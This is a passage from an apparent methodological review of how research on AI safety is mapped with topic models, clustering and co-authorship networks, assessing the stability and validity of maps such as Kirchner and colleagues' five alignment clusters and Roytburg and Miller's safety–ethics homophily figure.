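Suppose the program has reached the word "reward" in an abstract with 20 other words, 15 assigned to topic 1 and five to topic 2. "Reward" makes up 2% of topic 1 and 8% of topic 2. The weights are 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 for topic 1 and 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 for topic 2, so the program picks topic 2 with 57% probability. Real programs also add small constants to the counts so that no probability is zero, and the size of these constants is another setting.

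Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from a table with a row for each paper and a column for each word. The entries are usually TF-IDF weights, which are high for words that are frequent in one paper but rare in the rest of the corpus. The program looks for two smaller tables that reproduce the original as closely as possible when multiplied:

X ≈ W × H,

where X is the original table, W gives the amount of each topic in each paper, and H gives the weight of each word in each topic. None of the numbers can be negative, so each paper is a sum of topics. For example, a paper with weights of 2 for "jailbreak" and "attack" and 1 for "culture" and "survey" could be two parts jailbreaking and one part culture. If the mapmaker keeps only each paper's largest topic, the culture part disappears.

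BERTopic uses a language model to turn each paper's text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Another program, usually UMAP, reduces each list to a few numbers in a way meant to keep similar papers close together. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups of papers and leaves the rest unassigned. After the groups are formed, BERTopic picks out the words that best distinguish each one.

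A language-model classifier assigns papers to categories defined in its prompt instead of searching for topics. It works like the screening prompts described earlier, except that the model picks the category that fits each paper from a list.

| Method | Choices that can change the result |
|---|---|
| LDA | Number of topics, stop words, cut-offs for rare and common words, added constants, random seed |
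| NMF | Number of topics, stop words, cut-offs, word weights, starting values |
| BERTopic | Embedding model, dimension reduction, cluster size, number of topics, random seed |
| Language-model classifier | Model, prompt, category list |

The random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws. The same seed normally gives the same result if the data, settings and software have not changed.

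### Measuring agreement between two runs

The same topic can be number 3 in one run and number 7 in the next, so runs can't be compared by topic number. The Rand index compares pairs of papers instead. It is the share of pairs that are in the same topic in both runs or in different topics in both runs.

Suppose run 1 groups four papers as {1,2} and {3,4}, and run 2 groups them as {1,2,3} and {4}.

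| Pair | Run 1 | Run 2 | Same treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Together | Together | Yes |
| 1–3 | Apart | Together | No |
| 1–4 | Apart | Apart | Yes |
| 2–3 | Apart | Together | No |
| 2–4 | Apart | Apart | Yes |
| 3–4 | Together | Apart | No |

The runs agree on three of the six pairs, so the Rand index is 0.5. But this is no better than chance. Run 1 puts two pairs together and run 2 puts three together, so two unrelated groupings of these sizes would have an average of 2 × 3 / 6 = 1 pair together in both. That is exactly what happened here. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

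adjusted index = (A − E) / (M − E),

where A is the number of pairs together in both runs, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of pairs that each run puts together. Here A is 1, E is 1 and M is 2.5, so the adjusted index is 0.

The correction for chance agreement matters more when there are many topics, because any grouping then puts most pairs of documents in different topics. With ten topics of equal size, two random groupings would agree on about 82% of pairs.

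### Experiments on settings and samples

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, compared LDA with four neural topic models. They used 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US congressional bills, with two vocabulary sizes and four numbers of topics from 25 to 200. For each of the 16 combinations, they ran every model ten times with randomly chosen settings and matched the topics between runs. They measured the distance between matched topics on a scale from 0 (identical rankings of words) to 1 (no overlap). LDA's distances ranged from 0.22 to 0.41, and the neural models' from 0.38 to 0.84.

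Document rankings were less stable than word lists. When Hoyle and colleagues ranked documents by how strongly they belonged to each topic, the distances between LDA runs rose to 0.62–0.80. Two runs can therefore produce topics with similar word lists but quite different top papers, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which papers belong to a topic.

LDA's topics also generally matched human-assigned categories best, but its average adjusted Rand index was only 0.22 to 0.37. The score was low partly because the number of topics differed from the number of human categories, which was 114 for the bills and 279 for Wikipedia. The neural models were more stable when they used good default settings and only the seed changed, but LDA was still more stable in most cases. The test did not include BERTopic.

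Hoyle and colleagues also improved the results by grouping similar topics from the ten runs and averaging them. The combined topics matched the human categories better than the median run did in 97% of comparisons.

Small changes to the corpus can also affect the topics. Hecking and Leydesdorff (2018), in *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora*, used 6,638 descriptions of research impact that British universities had submitted for a national evaluation. Removing only 50 descriptions could give very different LDA topics, and the differences were larger when the model had more topics. Factor analysis of the same texts was much less sensitive. Some of the difference in the LDA topics may come from chance, because removing documents changes which random draws LDA uses for the remaining words, even with the same seed.

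Repeated runs on the full set, with eight topics, gave more stable results. The ten leading words of each topic varied, but the classification stayed similar, with a Cramér's V of about 0.7. This statistic measures how strongly two groupings are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect match.

Hecking and Leydesdorff originally wanted to reproduce an earlier topic model of these texts. A group that had worked on it told them this would be practically impossible because the earlier analysis had used different versions of the texts, the software might have changed, the random seed might be unknown, and the researcher responsible had left. Anyone who publishes a topic model of AI safety research can avoid most of these problems by releasing the texts, code, settings and seed.

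### Which words and embeddings to use

Removing rare words saves computing time and, on average, seems to do little harm. *How Document Sampling and Vocabulary Pruning Affect the Results of Topic Models* (2020) found that even extensive removal did not reduce topic quality for news articles, websites and tweets. It also found that a model of a random sample closely resembled a model of the whole corpus if the sample had more than 10,000 documents. Most AI safety corpora are much smaller and are not random samples, so their topics may differ considerably from those of the whole field.

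The best cut-off for rare words depends on whether one wants the topics to be accurate or distinct. *Analysing the Impact of Removing Infrequent Words on Topic Quality* (2023) used simulated documents whose true topics were known. In one set of simulations, LDA came closest to the true topics when the vocabulary left out words that occurred in fewer than 3% to 4.5% of the documents. By one measure, the topics were most distinct from one another at a cut-off of 0.5%, although cut-offs up to 4.5% did almost as well.

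In the 2026 conference survey's corpus, even the 0.5% cut-off is about 12 papers, so it would delete any term found only in the nine papers on control. The quality scores might not reflect this loss, because they mostly rate the topics the model found and are little affected by any it missed.

According to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017) found that removing very frequent words improved LDA's topics, while removing very rare ones made almost no difference. They suggested deleting words after running the model instead of before. This tidies each topic's list of top words, but the deleted words have already influenced how the model grouped the papers.

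The choice of language model for embeddings can determine whether a field seems to have clear divisions. *Bibliographic Coupling as Weak Supervision for Adapting Scientific Embeddings* (Neruda, Vidnerová and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of representing 704 papers on artificial consciousness. SPECTER2, a general model for scientific papers, made them all look much alike, with an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. The researchers then trained it further on pairs of papers that shared at least three references. They linked similar papers, clustered them, and calculated modularity, which is higher when the clusters are more distinct.

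| Representation | Modularity |
|---|---|
| SPECTER2 | 0.17 |
| SPECTER2 after further training | 0.51 |
| TF-IDF word weights | 0.56 |

Someone might conclude that the field has no clear divisions using SPECTER2, but that it does using TF-IDF. The networks had different numbers of links, but further training still raised modularity when Neruda and colleagues made the numbers equal. They caution that sharper clusters are not necessarily more accurate. They had no independent topic labels to check the clusters against, and they tested the further-trained model on its training papers.

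### Do topic models agree with co-word maps?

Leydesdorff and Nerghes (2015), in *Co-word Maps and Topic Modeling*, tested whether co-word maps and topic models group words the same way. They collected 687 Google Scholar records that mentioned the Leiden Ranking, a university ranking. They then made a co-word map of 56 frequent words and an LDA topic model with five topics of ten words each.

Across the 39 words that could be compared, a word's cluster on the map was uncorrelated with its LDA topic (Cramér's V = 0.24, p = 0.81). For example, the map clearly showed university rankings as a subject, but LDA put "university" and "ranking" in different topics.

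The test conditions were unfavorable to LDA. The records had only about seven usable words each, and Leydesdorff and Nerghes deliberately used the program's default settings, as an ordinary user might. They also applied an English stop-word list to records in several languages, so "la" and "los" appeared among the topic words. With only 39 words to compare, two unrelated groupings would typically have a V of about 0.3, and the result would have had to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant. The test is therefore good evidence against a close match but not against a weak one.

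The comparison of the 687 records also looked at words, while most people want to know how a topic model groups papers. Leydesdorff and Nerghes had compared both words and groupings on a single text of 26 paragraphs. The words again showed no significant match, but LDA and factor analysis grouped the paragraphs in related ways, with a V of 0.52. In the later study of 6,638 texts, six of LDA's eight topics had a clear counterpart in the factor analysis. Much of the disagreement over the 687 records may therefore come from how short they were.

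### Five clusters of alignment research in 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, made an early map of the field from 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts. They used SPECTER, the predecessor of SPECTER2, to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers. For the many posts without an abstract, they used the opening paragraphs. They then applied k-means, which sorts items into a number of clusters chosen in advance, and set that number to five.

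| Cluster | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and theory | 988 |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want and keeping AI from acting against it | 670 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 |

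The clusters add up to 3,201 articles, although the two sources had only 2,845 between them, so the sizes are not entirely reliable.

Kirchner and colleagues chose five clusters after plotting how closely the articles fitted their clusters as the number of clusters increased, and they acknowledge that the choice was partly subjective. They report that k-means gave consistent clusters across restarts. UMAP, which they used to draw the map, became unstable with fewer than 40 neighbours per article, so they used 250.

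They also trained a classifier to find more alignment papers on arXiv and redrew the map to include them. The five clusters were still recognisable, but the articles had kept their original cluster labels, so the test shows only that the old groups stayed together on the new map. It does not show that k-means would find the same groups again. The evidence is weaker still because the classifier picked the new papers for their similarity to papers already in the collection.

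Some of the divisions may reflect where people published. Theoretical work was mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The opening of a forum post reads differently from an abstract. Clustering the two sources separately would show whether the same subjects appear in both. The foundations cluster may also reflect the habits of a few writers, since its five most prolific authors wrote up to 444 of its 988 articles.

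Governance is probably the topic most likely to reappear under other settings, because its vocabulary differs so much from that of technical work. The boundary between agents and tools is less likely to last. It made sense when most agents came from reinforcement learning and language models mainly produced text, but developers now build agents from language models.

### Ten topics in sociotechnical alignment

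*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* used one topic model to help select its papers and another to describe them. It started with 1,089 papers from the ACL Anthology, a collection of language-processing research, that matched at least two of seven search terms, including "align", "value" and "moral". BERTopic sorted the papers into 20 clusters and left 285 in a mixed group. The researchers then discarded ten clusters that seemed to be about other subjects, leaving 790 papers.

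This first step is probably the least stable part of the study. UMAP used only two neighbours for each paper, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' map became unstable below 40. The corpora differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but another random seed could well have given different clusters. The researchers would then have discarded different papers without anyone reading them individually. The discarded clusters included 33 papers on translation and multilingual text and 27 on recommender systems and user preferences. Keeping these papers might have made the final topics on multilingual alignment and personalisation larger.

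Three annotators read the remaining titles and abstracts and found 497 papers about alignment. They judged 206 purely technical and 291 sociotechnical, meaning that they also dealt with how AI should behave in society. The final corpus had 281 papers, which were the sociotechnical ones minus ten that went beyond text, for example to images.

The split between 206 and 291 therefore comes from human judgment, not a topic model. The annotators practised on two sets of 50 papers, and their agreement on whether a paper had a social aspect rose from a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 to 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They then divided up the rest. Search terms such as "moral" and "value" favoured sociotechnical papers, so the split does not show that 59% of alignment research is sociotechnical.

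For the 281 papers, the researchers used NMF with these settings:

- It used TF-IDF weights for single words and two-word phrases, without English stop words.
- It excluded terms that occurred in only one abstract or in more than 90% of them, and kept at most 4,000 terms.
- It looked for ten topics, with a random seed of 42, and assigned each paper to its strongest topic.

The random seed probably made little difference, because the program calculated its starting values from the table of words. The number of topics matters more. The earlier BERTopic clusters give a rough idea of which topics a different method might also find, since they came from a larger set that contained the same papers.

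| NMF topics (281 papers) | Closest BERTopic cluster (1,089 papers) |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and red teaming (32) | Safety, jailbreaks and defences (53) |
| Cultural alignment (16) | Cultural alignment (22) |
| Human feedback and reward models (39); preference data (36) | Preference optimisation and reward models (211) |
| Values (28); moral beliefs (22) | Moral reasoning, ethics and values (42) |
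| Bias, veracity and stereotyping (45) | Social bias, stereotypes and fairness (14) |
| Factuality and consistency in dialogue (17) | None |

Jailbreaking and cultural alignment appear in both lists and would probably appear under other settings too. The splits between values and morals, and between human feedback and preference data, look more like results of asking for ten topics. The researchers later merged both pairs into broader headings.

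The bias topic is the most doubtful. NMF put 45 papers in it, but BERTopic put only 14 in its bias cluster and the annotators labelled only 19 as bias and fairness. NMF had to give every paper a topic, while BERTopic could leave some out, so NMF's bias topic may have collected papers that did not fit elsewhere. Even when another method finds the same topic, its size can change. The annotators labelled 62 papers as safety, nearly twice as many as NMF put under jailbreaks. The corpus and the code for building it are public, so anyone could try eight or 12 topics and calculate the adjusted Rand index.

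### What changes a language model's answer?

A classifier with a fixed list of categories labels each paper separately, so adding or removing other papers does not change a paper's label, as it can with a topic model. This makes it easier to compare different years or conferences. But the classifier can only find topics on its list, and a paper that fits two categories may end up in either one.

Silva disagrees with Roytburg and Miller over which papers are about safety, perhaps partly because they used different definitions and different language models. To separate these effects, one would change the definitions, the order of the categories and the model one at a time, and count how many papers switch category after each change.

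Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared a language model's scores with their own. They had GPT-6 Luna score safety and ethics papers from 1 to 4 on how much each engaged with the other field and how far it integrated the two. They chose a four-point scale so that the model could not default to a middle score when uncertain. They then scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had placed in one of the rarer groups, and a random 100 from the large group that had little to do with the other field.

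Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's initial agreement with the model was moderate at best, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The final figures therefore no longer measure independent agreement, though some of the first scores may well have been mistakes.

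The check also provides little evidence about papers the model may have missed. The model had put about 3,360 papers in the large group, and the researchers read only 100 of them. Even if they had found no errors, the true error rate could have been as high as 3%, or about 100 papers, which would be a lot compared with the 163 papers in the final rarer groups.

A language model can also draw up the categories itself. For those 163 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6.1 Sol read one paper at a time and add codes for risks and remedies to a shared list. It then went through all the papers again in a different random order and revised the list, ending with 94 codes in 15 themes. The second pass reduces the influence of whichever papers came first. But as in a topic model, the categories still depend on the corpus and on chance, so another run could produce a different list.

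## How can one tell whether a cluster is a real research topic?

Clustering algorithms usually divide a set of papers into clusters even if the papers have no natural groups. To check whether a cluster is a topic that researchers work on, a mapmaker can compare the map with random networks, redraw it many times, test it against a different kind of evidence, or compare it with topics that specialists recognise. Many clusters pass one of these tests but fail another.

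### Clusters in random networks

Suppose someone shuffles 100 papers, arranges them in a circle and links each paper to its two neighbours. Chance alone decides which papers are neighbours, and the circle has no gaps, so the network contains no real groups. But cutting the circle into ten stretches of ten papers leaves 90 of the 100 links inside a stretch. Modularity, in its simplest form, is the share of links inside clusters minus the share one would expect by chance. Each stretch has a tenth of the link ends, so chance would put (1/10)², or 1%, of the links inside it. The modularity is therefore

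Q = 0.9 − 10 × (1/10)² = 0.8.

The maximum is 1, so a score of 0.8 could easily pass for strong evidence of ten separate topics.

The modularity score is so high because each paper has only two links. Random networks with more links per paper tend to score lower, so no single modularity value separates real clusters from accidental ones. The mapmaker needs a null model, a randomised version of the same data, for comparison.

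A program can randomize a citation network by repeatedly picking two citations and swapping their targets. If paper 1 cites A and paper 2 cites B, then paper 1 cites B and paper 2 cites A after the swap. Every paper keeps its number of references and every cited work keeps its number of citations, but the original pattern of who cites whom is lost. Swapping only between papers from the same year stops a paper from citing work that did not exist yet.

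The mapmaker then clusters perhaps 100 of these shuffled networks with the same settings as the real one. If the real map has a modularity of 0.6 and the shuffled networks have modularities between 0.3 and 0.35, chance is a poor explanation for the real map's clusters. If the shuffled networks also have modularities around 0.6, the real map's modularity is not evidence of groups.

A null model can also test the connections between clusters. In *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of research specialties?*, Held and Velden (2019) drew a link between two topics only if there were more citations between them than a random model predicted.

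A cluster can beat a null model without being a research topic, because papers can have many other things in common. *Clustering Scientific Publications Based on Citation Relations*, a comparison of clustering methods, reports that one version of Louvain, a widely used algorithm, produced some large clusters without an easily recognisable topic. In some of them, many of the papers were about the same country or region, such as China or Africa. Chance probably does not explain these clusters, but most people would not call them research topics.

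### Redrawing the map many times

The circle of 100 papers can also be cut into ten equal stretches in ten different ways, and all ten maps would have a modularity of 0.8. Two neighbouring papers would share a cluster on nine of the ten maps, papers five places apart on five, and papers ten or more places apart on none. The number falls gradually with distance because the circle has no boundaries. If the network had ten well-separated groups, most pairs would share a cluster on nearly all the maps or on hardly any.

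Boyack and Klavans used this idea when they kept only the pairs of papers that landed together in at least six of ten runs, but those runs all used the same settings. A stricter test changes the settings too. For a map of AI safety research, it could work like this:

1. List the reasonable settings before drawing anything. For example, two corpora (a narrow and a broad definition of safety), two kinds of link (bibliographic coupling and text similarity), two citation thresholds, three resolutions and ten random seeds give 240 maps.
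2. Draw all 240 and keep every result, including the maps that look wrong.
3. For each pair of papers, divide the number of maps on which they share a cluster by the number of maps that include both.
4. Repeat the calculation separately for each kind of link and each resolution.
5. Do the same with shuffled networks to see how often pairs stay together by chance.
6. Report a group as stable if nearly all its pairs stay together on, say, at least 80% of the maps, and list the papers that move around.

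This takes little computation, since the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 conference survey form about 2.7 million pairs. The 80% cut-off is arbitrary, so it helps to publish the figures for all the pairs and let others choose their own.

The separate calculations in step 4 matter because an average can hide a clear pattern. Suppose two papers share a cluster on all 120 text maps and on none of the 120 coupling maps. The results are consistent within each type of map because the papers use the same words but draw on different literature, yet the overall figure of 50% makes the pair look unstable. Resolution can also mislead, since two papers that stay together only on the coarsest maps may share a broad area but not a topic.

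*The Affective Science Network*, a map of research on emotion, divided a citation network into 69 communities of at least 100 papers, then repeated the clustering on 200 subsamples. The number of communities stayed between 68 and 70. The groupings had an average normalised mutual information of 0.67, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The paper interprets both results as signs of a robust structure. The steady number of communities is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on the resolution setting. The average of 0.67 is stronger evidence, but a fair number of papers could still have changed communities.

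Held and Velden clustered papers on invasion biology, the study of species that spread outside their native range, at two resolutions, once into six clusters and once into 16. Although the two runs were independent, two of the six clusters, on marine invasions and on trees and pests, stayed largely the same, and others split into narrower topics. This consistency is encouraging, but both runs used the same algorithm and citations.

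Repeating the mapping with different settings can show that a cluster does not depend on the mapmaker's choices, but a misleading cluster can also be stable. Small and Griffith's biomedical cluster, for example, mixed different specialties but survived stricter settings because those specialties did cite the same laboratory methods. *Topic models do not model topics* likewise argues that a topic model's statistical reliability does not guarantee that its topics are valid concepts.

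### Checking a map against evidence it did not use

If a cluster appears both in a map based on reference lists and in one based on words, it is unlikely to be the result of odd citation habits or ambiguous vocabulary. But the choice of measure matters when comparing such maps. Boyack and Klavans (2018), in *Accurately identifying topics using text*, sorted over 23 million records from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, into about 50,000 clusters by the similarity of their text. They made one version using each paper's 12 closest matches and another using 40, and compared both with an existing map based on direct citations.

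| Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the references of 17,873 long-bibliography papers fell in the same clusters | Citation map did better |
| Share of text similarity that fell inside clusters | Over 60% for the text maps, 40% for the citation map |
| Whether papers that acknowledged the same grant fell in the same cluster (263 million pairs) | No difference |

Each kind of map did better on its own kind of evidence, as Boyack and Klavans had expected. They consider the grants the most objective yardstick because neither kind of map used them, and they conclude that the maps are about equally accurate. The clusters could still differ, since two maps could each keep half of the grant pairs together without keeping the same half. Grants are also an imperfect test, because a large one can pay for work on several topics.

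Grant records in AI safety may not be good enough to check whether a cluster is a real topic, because so much of the work comes from companies and independent researchers. Workshop programmes or the tags on Alignment Forum posts could serve instead, as long as the mapmaker did not use them to build the map.

### Which kinds of topic end up in one cluster?

Another approach is to test whether a map groups the papers on each topic together, using topics that people have labelled. The US National Library of Medicine assigns subject headings to the papers in PubMed, partly automatically. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, used 10,191 of these headings to test maps of 2,941,119 papers from 2013 to 2017. They clustered the papers once by citations and once by text, each at three levels of detail, from about 300 clusters to more than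 20,000.

For each heading, they picked the clusters with the most papers on it until these covered at least 25%, 50% or 75% of all the papers with that heading. They then calculated

purity = papers with the heading in the chosen clusters / all papers in the chosen clusters.

For example, suppose 1,000 papers have the heading "asthma", and two clusters of 600 papers each contain 300 and 240 of them. Together they cover 54% of the asthma papers, which meets the 50% target, and their purity is 45%, because 540 of their 1,200 papers are about asthma. If asthma papers made up only a few per cent of every cluster, someone browsing the map would not find the topic.

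Bascur and colleagues ranked 14 broad categories of heading by purity under 45 combinations of cluster size, coverage and topic size. Diseases, organisms, anatomy, psychology, and medical techniques and equipment generally ranked highest. Health care, disciplines and occupations, information science and geography ranked lowest. In the full rankings in their preprint, diseases came first and geography last under all 45 combinations for the citation maps.

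This is probably because most papers have several topics but only one place on the map. A paper on malaria in Kenya is about a disease, a parasite and a country, and these maps would tend to put it with other papers on malaria. An AI safety paper on jailbreaking medical chatbots also involves a method of attack, an application and a risk to patients. If maps of AI safety research favour methods the way biomedical maps favour diseases, work on a particular risk could be scattered over many clusters and look scarcer than it is.

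The text maps had the same five best and four worst categories as the citation maps. Agreement between the two doesn't rule out this problem, because both can scatter the same topics. According to Bascur and colleagues, *Comparison of Topic Extraction Approaches and Results* (Velden, Boyack and Gläser, 2017) found that citation and text maps were substantially similar, but that citations were better at separating topics that shared an ambiguous word. AI safety research uses "alignment" in several senses, which is a good reason to draw both kinds of map.

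Bascur and colleagues used only one clustering algorithm, one citation measure and one text measure, and they warn that other fields may give different results. The poor result for information science is based on papers in a biomedical database, so it does not mean that maps of computing research are unreliable.

Held, Laudel and Gläser (2021), in *Challenges to the validity of topic reconstruction*, ran a stricter test in atomic, molecular and optical physics, where they could independently establish which papers belonged to certain topics. They tried direct citation and bibliographic coupling, each with the Leiden and Infomap clustering algorithms. None of the four combinations reproduced all the small topics at any one resolution, and none reproduced the medium-sized topics at all. They conclude that nobody can currently predict which method will find which topics, and that finding most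 of them probably takes several methods. Held (2022) points out in *Know thy tools! Limits of popular algorithms used for topic reconstruction* that these general-purpose algorithms were not designed for bibliometric tasks, which may partly explain the results.

Held and Velden clustered 25,680 invasion biology papers separately from other research, and also looked them up on an existing map of more than 20 million publications from all of science. Both maps had a large cluster on invasive plants, with almost a quarter of the papers. But over 90% of the papers fell into 16 clusters on the field's own map and 91 on the global one. Many of the smaller clusters were about a particular organism, such as crabs, oysters or jellyfish. Only one global cluster consisted mostly of invasion biology papers. According to Bascur and colleagues, Held and Velden also found clusters about organisms instead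 of invasion biology in their fuller 2022 article.

A global map could easily scatter AI safety papers in the same way. Toner and Acharya's reward learning clusters, for example, belonged to research on human-robot interaction. The lack of an AI safety cluster on a global map would not show that the field doesn't exist, just as the scattered crab and oyster papers don't show that invasion biology doesn't exist.

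### Can a cluster be real if experts don't recognise it?

A cluster of crab papers can be legitimate even if someone was looking for invasion biology. People who study crabs presumably read and cite one another, and they would find the cluster useful. Bascur and colleagues cite a similar argument by Newman and Clauset, who work on complex networks, that clusters can describe meaningful structure in the data even when they do not match the expected categories. *Towards multiple ontologies in science mapping. A tribute to Loet Leydesdorff* adds that at finer levels of detail, science does not seem to follow a single scheme of categories. Some papers may belong together because of their methods and others because of the object they study. Velden and colleagues declined to treat any one set of topics as the correct answer because they assumed that several perspectives were equally valid.

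This is a good defence of individual clusters, but if every cluster counts as some kind of structure, no result could show that a map is wrong. Mapmakers can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what a cluster should predict. For example, if a cluster of papers on AI deception is a real community, its authors' next papers should cite other papers in the cluster more often than they cite similar papers outside it. A cluster that predicts nothing beyond the data used to make it is not much use, even if it is stable.

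Many mapmakers show the map to specialists and ask whether it looks right. Jochen Gläser, who worked on the physics test, has criticised this method, and Bascur and colleagues summarise the objections. Specialists tend to approve most of a map and dispute minor details, which makes the result inconclusive. They may judge the map by different criteria, favour their own subfields and know little about the others. Seeing the map may also change how they think about the field.

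Specialists may disagree about how their field is structured. For a dissertation on invasion biology, Enders asked experts about the field's main hypotheses and was surprised to find that they had no consistent picture of its structure. Two methods of analyzing co-citations of the key papers each produced a clear map. A clear map may therefore make a field look more settled than it is to the people working in it.

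A blind test would be more informative. The mapmaker could give specialists sets of five papers, four from one cluster and one from a neighbouring cluster, and ask them to pick the odd one out. Someone guessing would get about ten out of 50 sets right. A much higher score would show that specialists can see what the papers in a cluster have in common, although it would not show whether the cluster was missing half of the topic.

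### The 2025 shallow review as a yardstick

AI safety has no equivalent of library subject headings, but the 2025 shallow review comes close for technical work. According to its *Methodology*, the team tried automated clustering but found it "wasn't very good". They also asked a language model to revise their categories to fit the papers, with similar results. They ended up sorting about 800 links by hand into about 70 research agendas. They started from the previous year's list, their own expertise and an initial collection of papers, then split and merged agendas as they went.

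The team's verdict is only modest evidence against clustering. They do not say which algorithm or settings they used, or how they judged the result. They may have rejected the clusters mainly for not matching the agendas they already had in mind. Still, they knew the papers well and had a strong incentive to save work, so the automated clusters were probably not much help for their purpose.

One reason may be that different things can hold an agenda together. The *Methodology* says that its papers may share methods, aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Text similarity would probably be best at detecting shared methods, and co-authorship at detecting collaborators. Shared aims are harder to detect, because two groups can pursue the same aim with different techniques and rarely cite each other. Agendas also vary in how united they are. The *Methodology* contrasts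 Anthropic's very coherent work on circuits, the internal mechanisms of language models, with the huge, leaderless effort to align models step by step as companies develop them. Missing the circuits agenda is a more serious problem for a map than splitting up the leaderless effort.

Anyone with a map of recent technical papers could test it against the review, using the method Bascur and colleagues used to test theirs. Suppose the review lists 20 papers under one agenda, and a map puts 16 of them in a cluster of 40. The cluster has 80% of the agenda's papers, which is good evidence that the map has found the agenda. The cluster's purity, the share of its papers that the review lists under the agenda, is only 40%. This is harder to interpret, because the other 24 papers may be about something else, or they may belong to the agenda and be missing from the review. Since the review isn't presented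 as complete, low purity is weaker evidence against a map than finding an agenda's papers scattered across many clusters.

Each agenda also has only about 11 links on average (800 links across 70 agendas), so one or two papers can change an agenda's score considerably. Because the review lets a paper appear under several agendas, a map that puts each paper in only one cluster could not match the review perfectly.

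The review would also not be an entirely neutral benchmark, because a language model suggested an agenda for each link before the team reclassified the links. If those suggestions influenced the team's final choices, the comparison would favour text-based maps over citation-based ones.

The review covers roughly one year, from the end of November 2024, and leaves out policy and misuse, so it cannot be used to test clusters on those subjects or to show whether safety and ethics are separate. It also cannot show that a cluster missing from its list is spurious. Its broadest division is also a matter of choice. In 2024 the review divided the field into controlling AI systems and understanding them. In 2025 it divided the field into black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which looks inside the model. A map of the same papers could match one division well and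 the other badly.

The outside researchers who checked the review commented on a finished draft, so their approval is weak evidence for the categories themselves. A more useful check would be for another team to sort the same 800 links without seeing the original agendas, and then to calculate the adjusted Rand index between the two classifications. If the teams agreed only moderately, it would be unfair to expect an algorithm to match either closely.

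## Are AI safety and AI ethics researchers separate communities?

Someone who calls AI safety and AI ethics separate communities may mean that researchers in the two fields rarely write papers together, rarely cite each other, use different words or have different goals. Any of these can be true without the others.

There is good evidence that researchers tend to stay within one of the two fields, although the best-known figure overstates the gap. The fields also use different words, often for similar problems. No one seems to have directly counted the citations between them, and the evidence on whether their aims differ is mixed.

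### Roytburg and Miller's network of authors

Roytburg and Miller collected papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four cover AI and machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or secure machine learning. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available. The keyword search and language-model screening described earlier left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

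The screening itself was probably reliable. In the preprint's appendix, Roytburg and Miller report checking 120 of the model's decisions by hand, and the two annotators agreed with it on 91% and 94% of them. But the model only decided which papers stayed in the corpus. To label a paper as safety or ethics, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords and calculated

score = safety keywords found / (safety keywords found + ethics keywords found).

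A paper counts as purely safety if it scores 1, purely ethics if it scores 0, and mixed if it scores anything in between. This measure is crude. "Interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one, so the label of a paper about opaque models can depend on which word it uses. "Testing" is also a safety keyword, so a study of biased hiring software could count as mixed because it mentions testing.

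Roytburg and Miller then labelled each author in the same way, using the combined scores of that author's papers. They dropped the 16,126 authors (78%) who had only one paper in the corpus, because otherwise the network would have been too sparse and the results would have depended on how many such authors each field had.

| | Purely safety | Purely ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
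| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of collaborations are between two researchers who both work exclusively on safety or both work exclusively on ethics. They compared this figure with two null models, running each 1,000 times. One shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors and left the links alone. The other rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of co-authors. Neither model was at all likely to produce a homophily that high.

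### How did they count the mixed authors?

That conclusion can't be right as worded, because half of the authors in the network are mixed. The labels also mean that a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never share a paper. Every paper by a purely safety author is a safety paper, and anyone who helped write one can't be labelled purely ethics. Any collaboration across the divide must therefore involve at least one mixed author, so the result depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated mixed authors.

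Neither the preprint nor the version published in July 2026 explains this, but one can work it out from the other figures. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of the collaborations involving a safety researcher are with another safety researcher, and that the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. Suppose every author belongs to one of two groups, and that 1,000 collaborations consist of

- 469 between two safety researchers,
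- 362 between two ethics researchers, and
- 169 between one of each.

Suppose that every researcher belongs to either safety or ethics, and that of 1,000 collaborations, 469 are within safety, 362 are within ethics, and 169 are between the two. Then 73.5% of the 638 collaborations involving a safety researcher stay within safety, 68.2% of the 531 involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics, and 83.1% of all 1,000 stay within one group. With only two groups, any two of these percentages determine the third. The figures Roytburg and Miller published fit this relationship here and, within rounding, in the nine other networks for which they give all three. They almost certainly assigned each author who had worked in both fields to one group, probably the one with more of that author's work. Their code is public, so anyone could confirm this.

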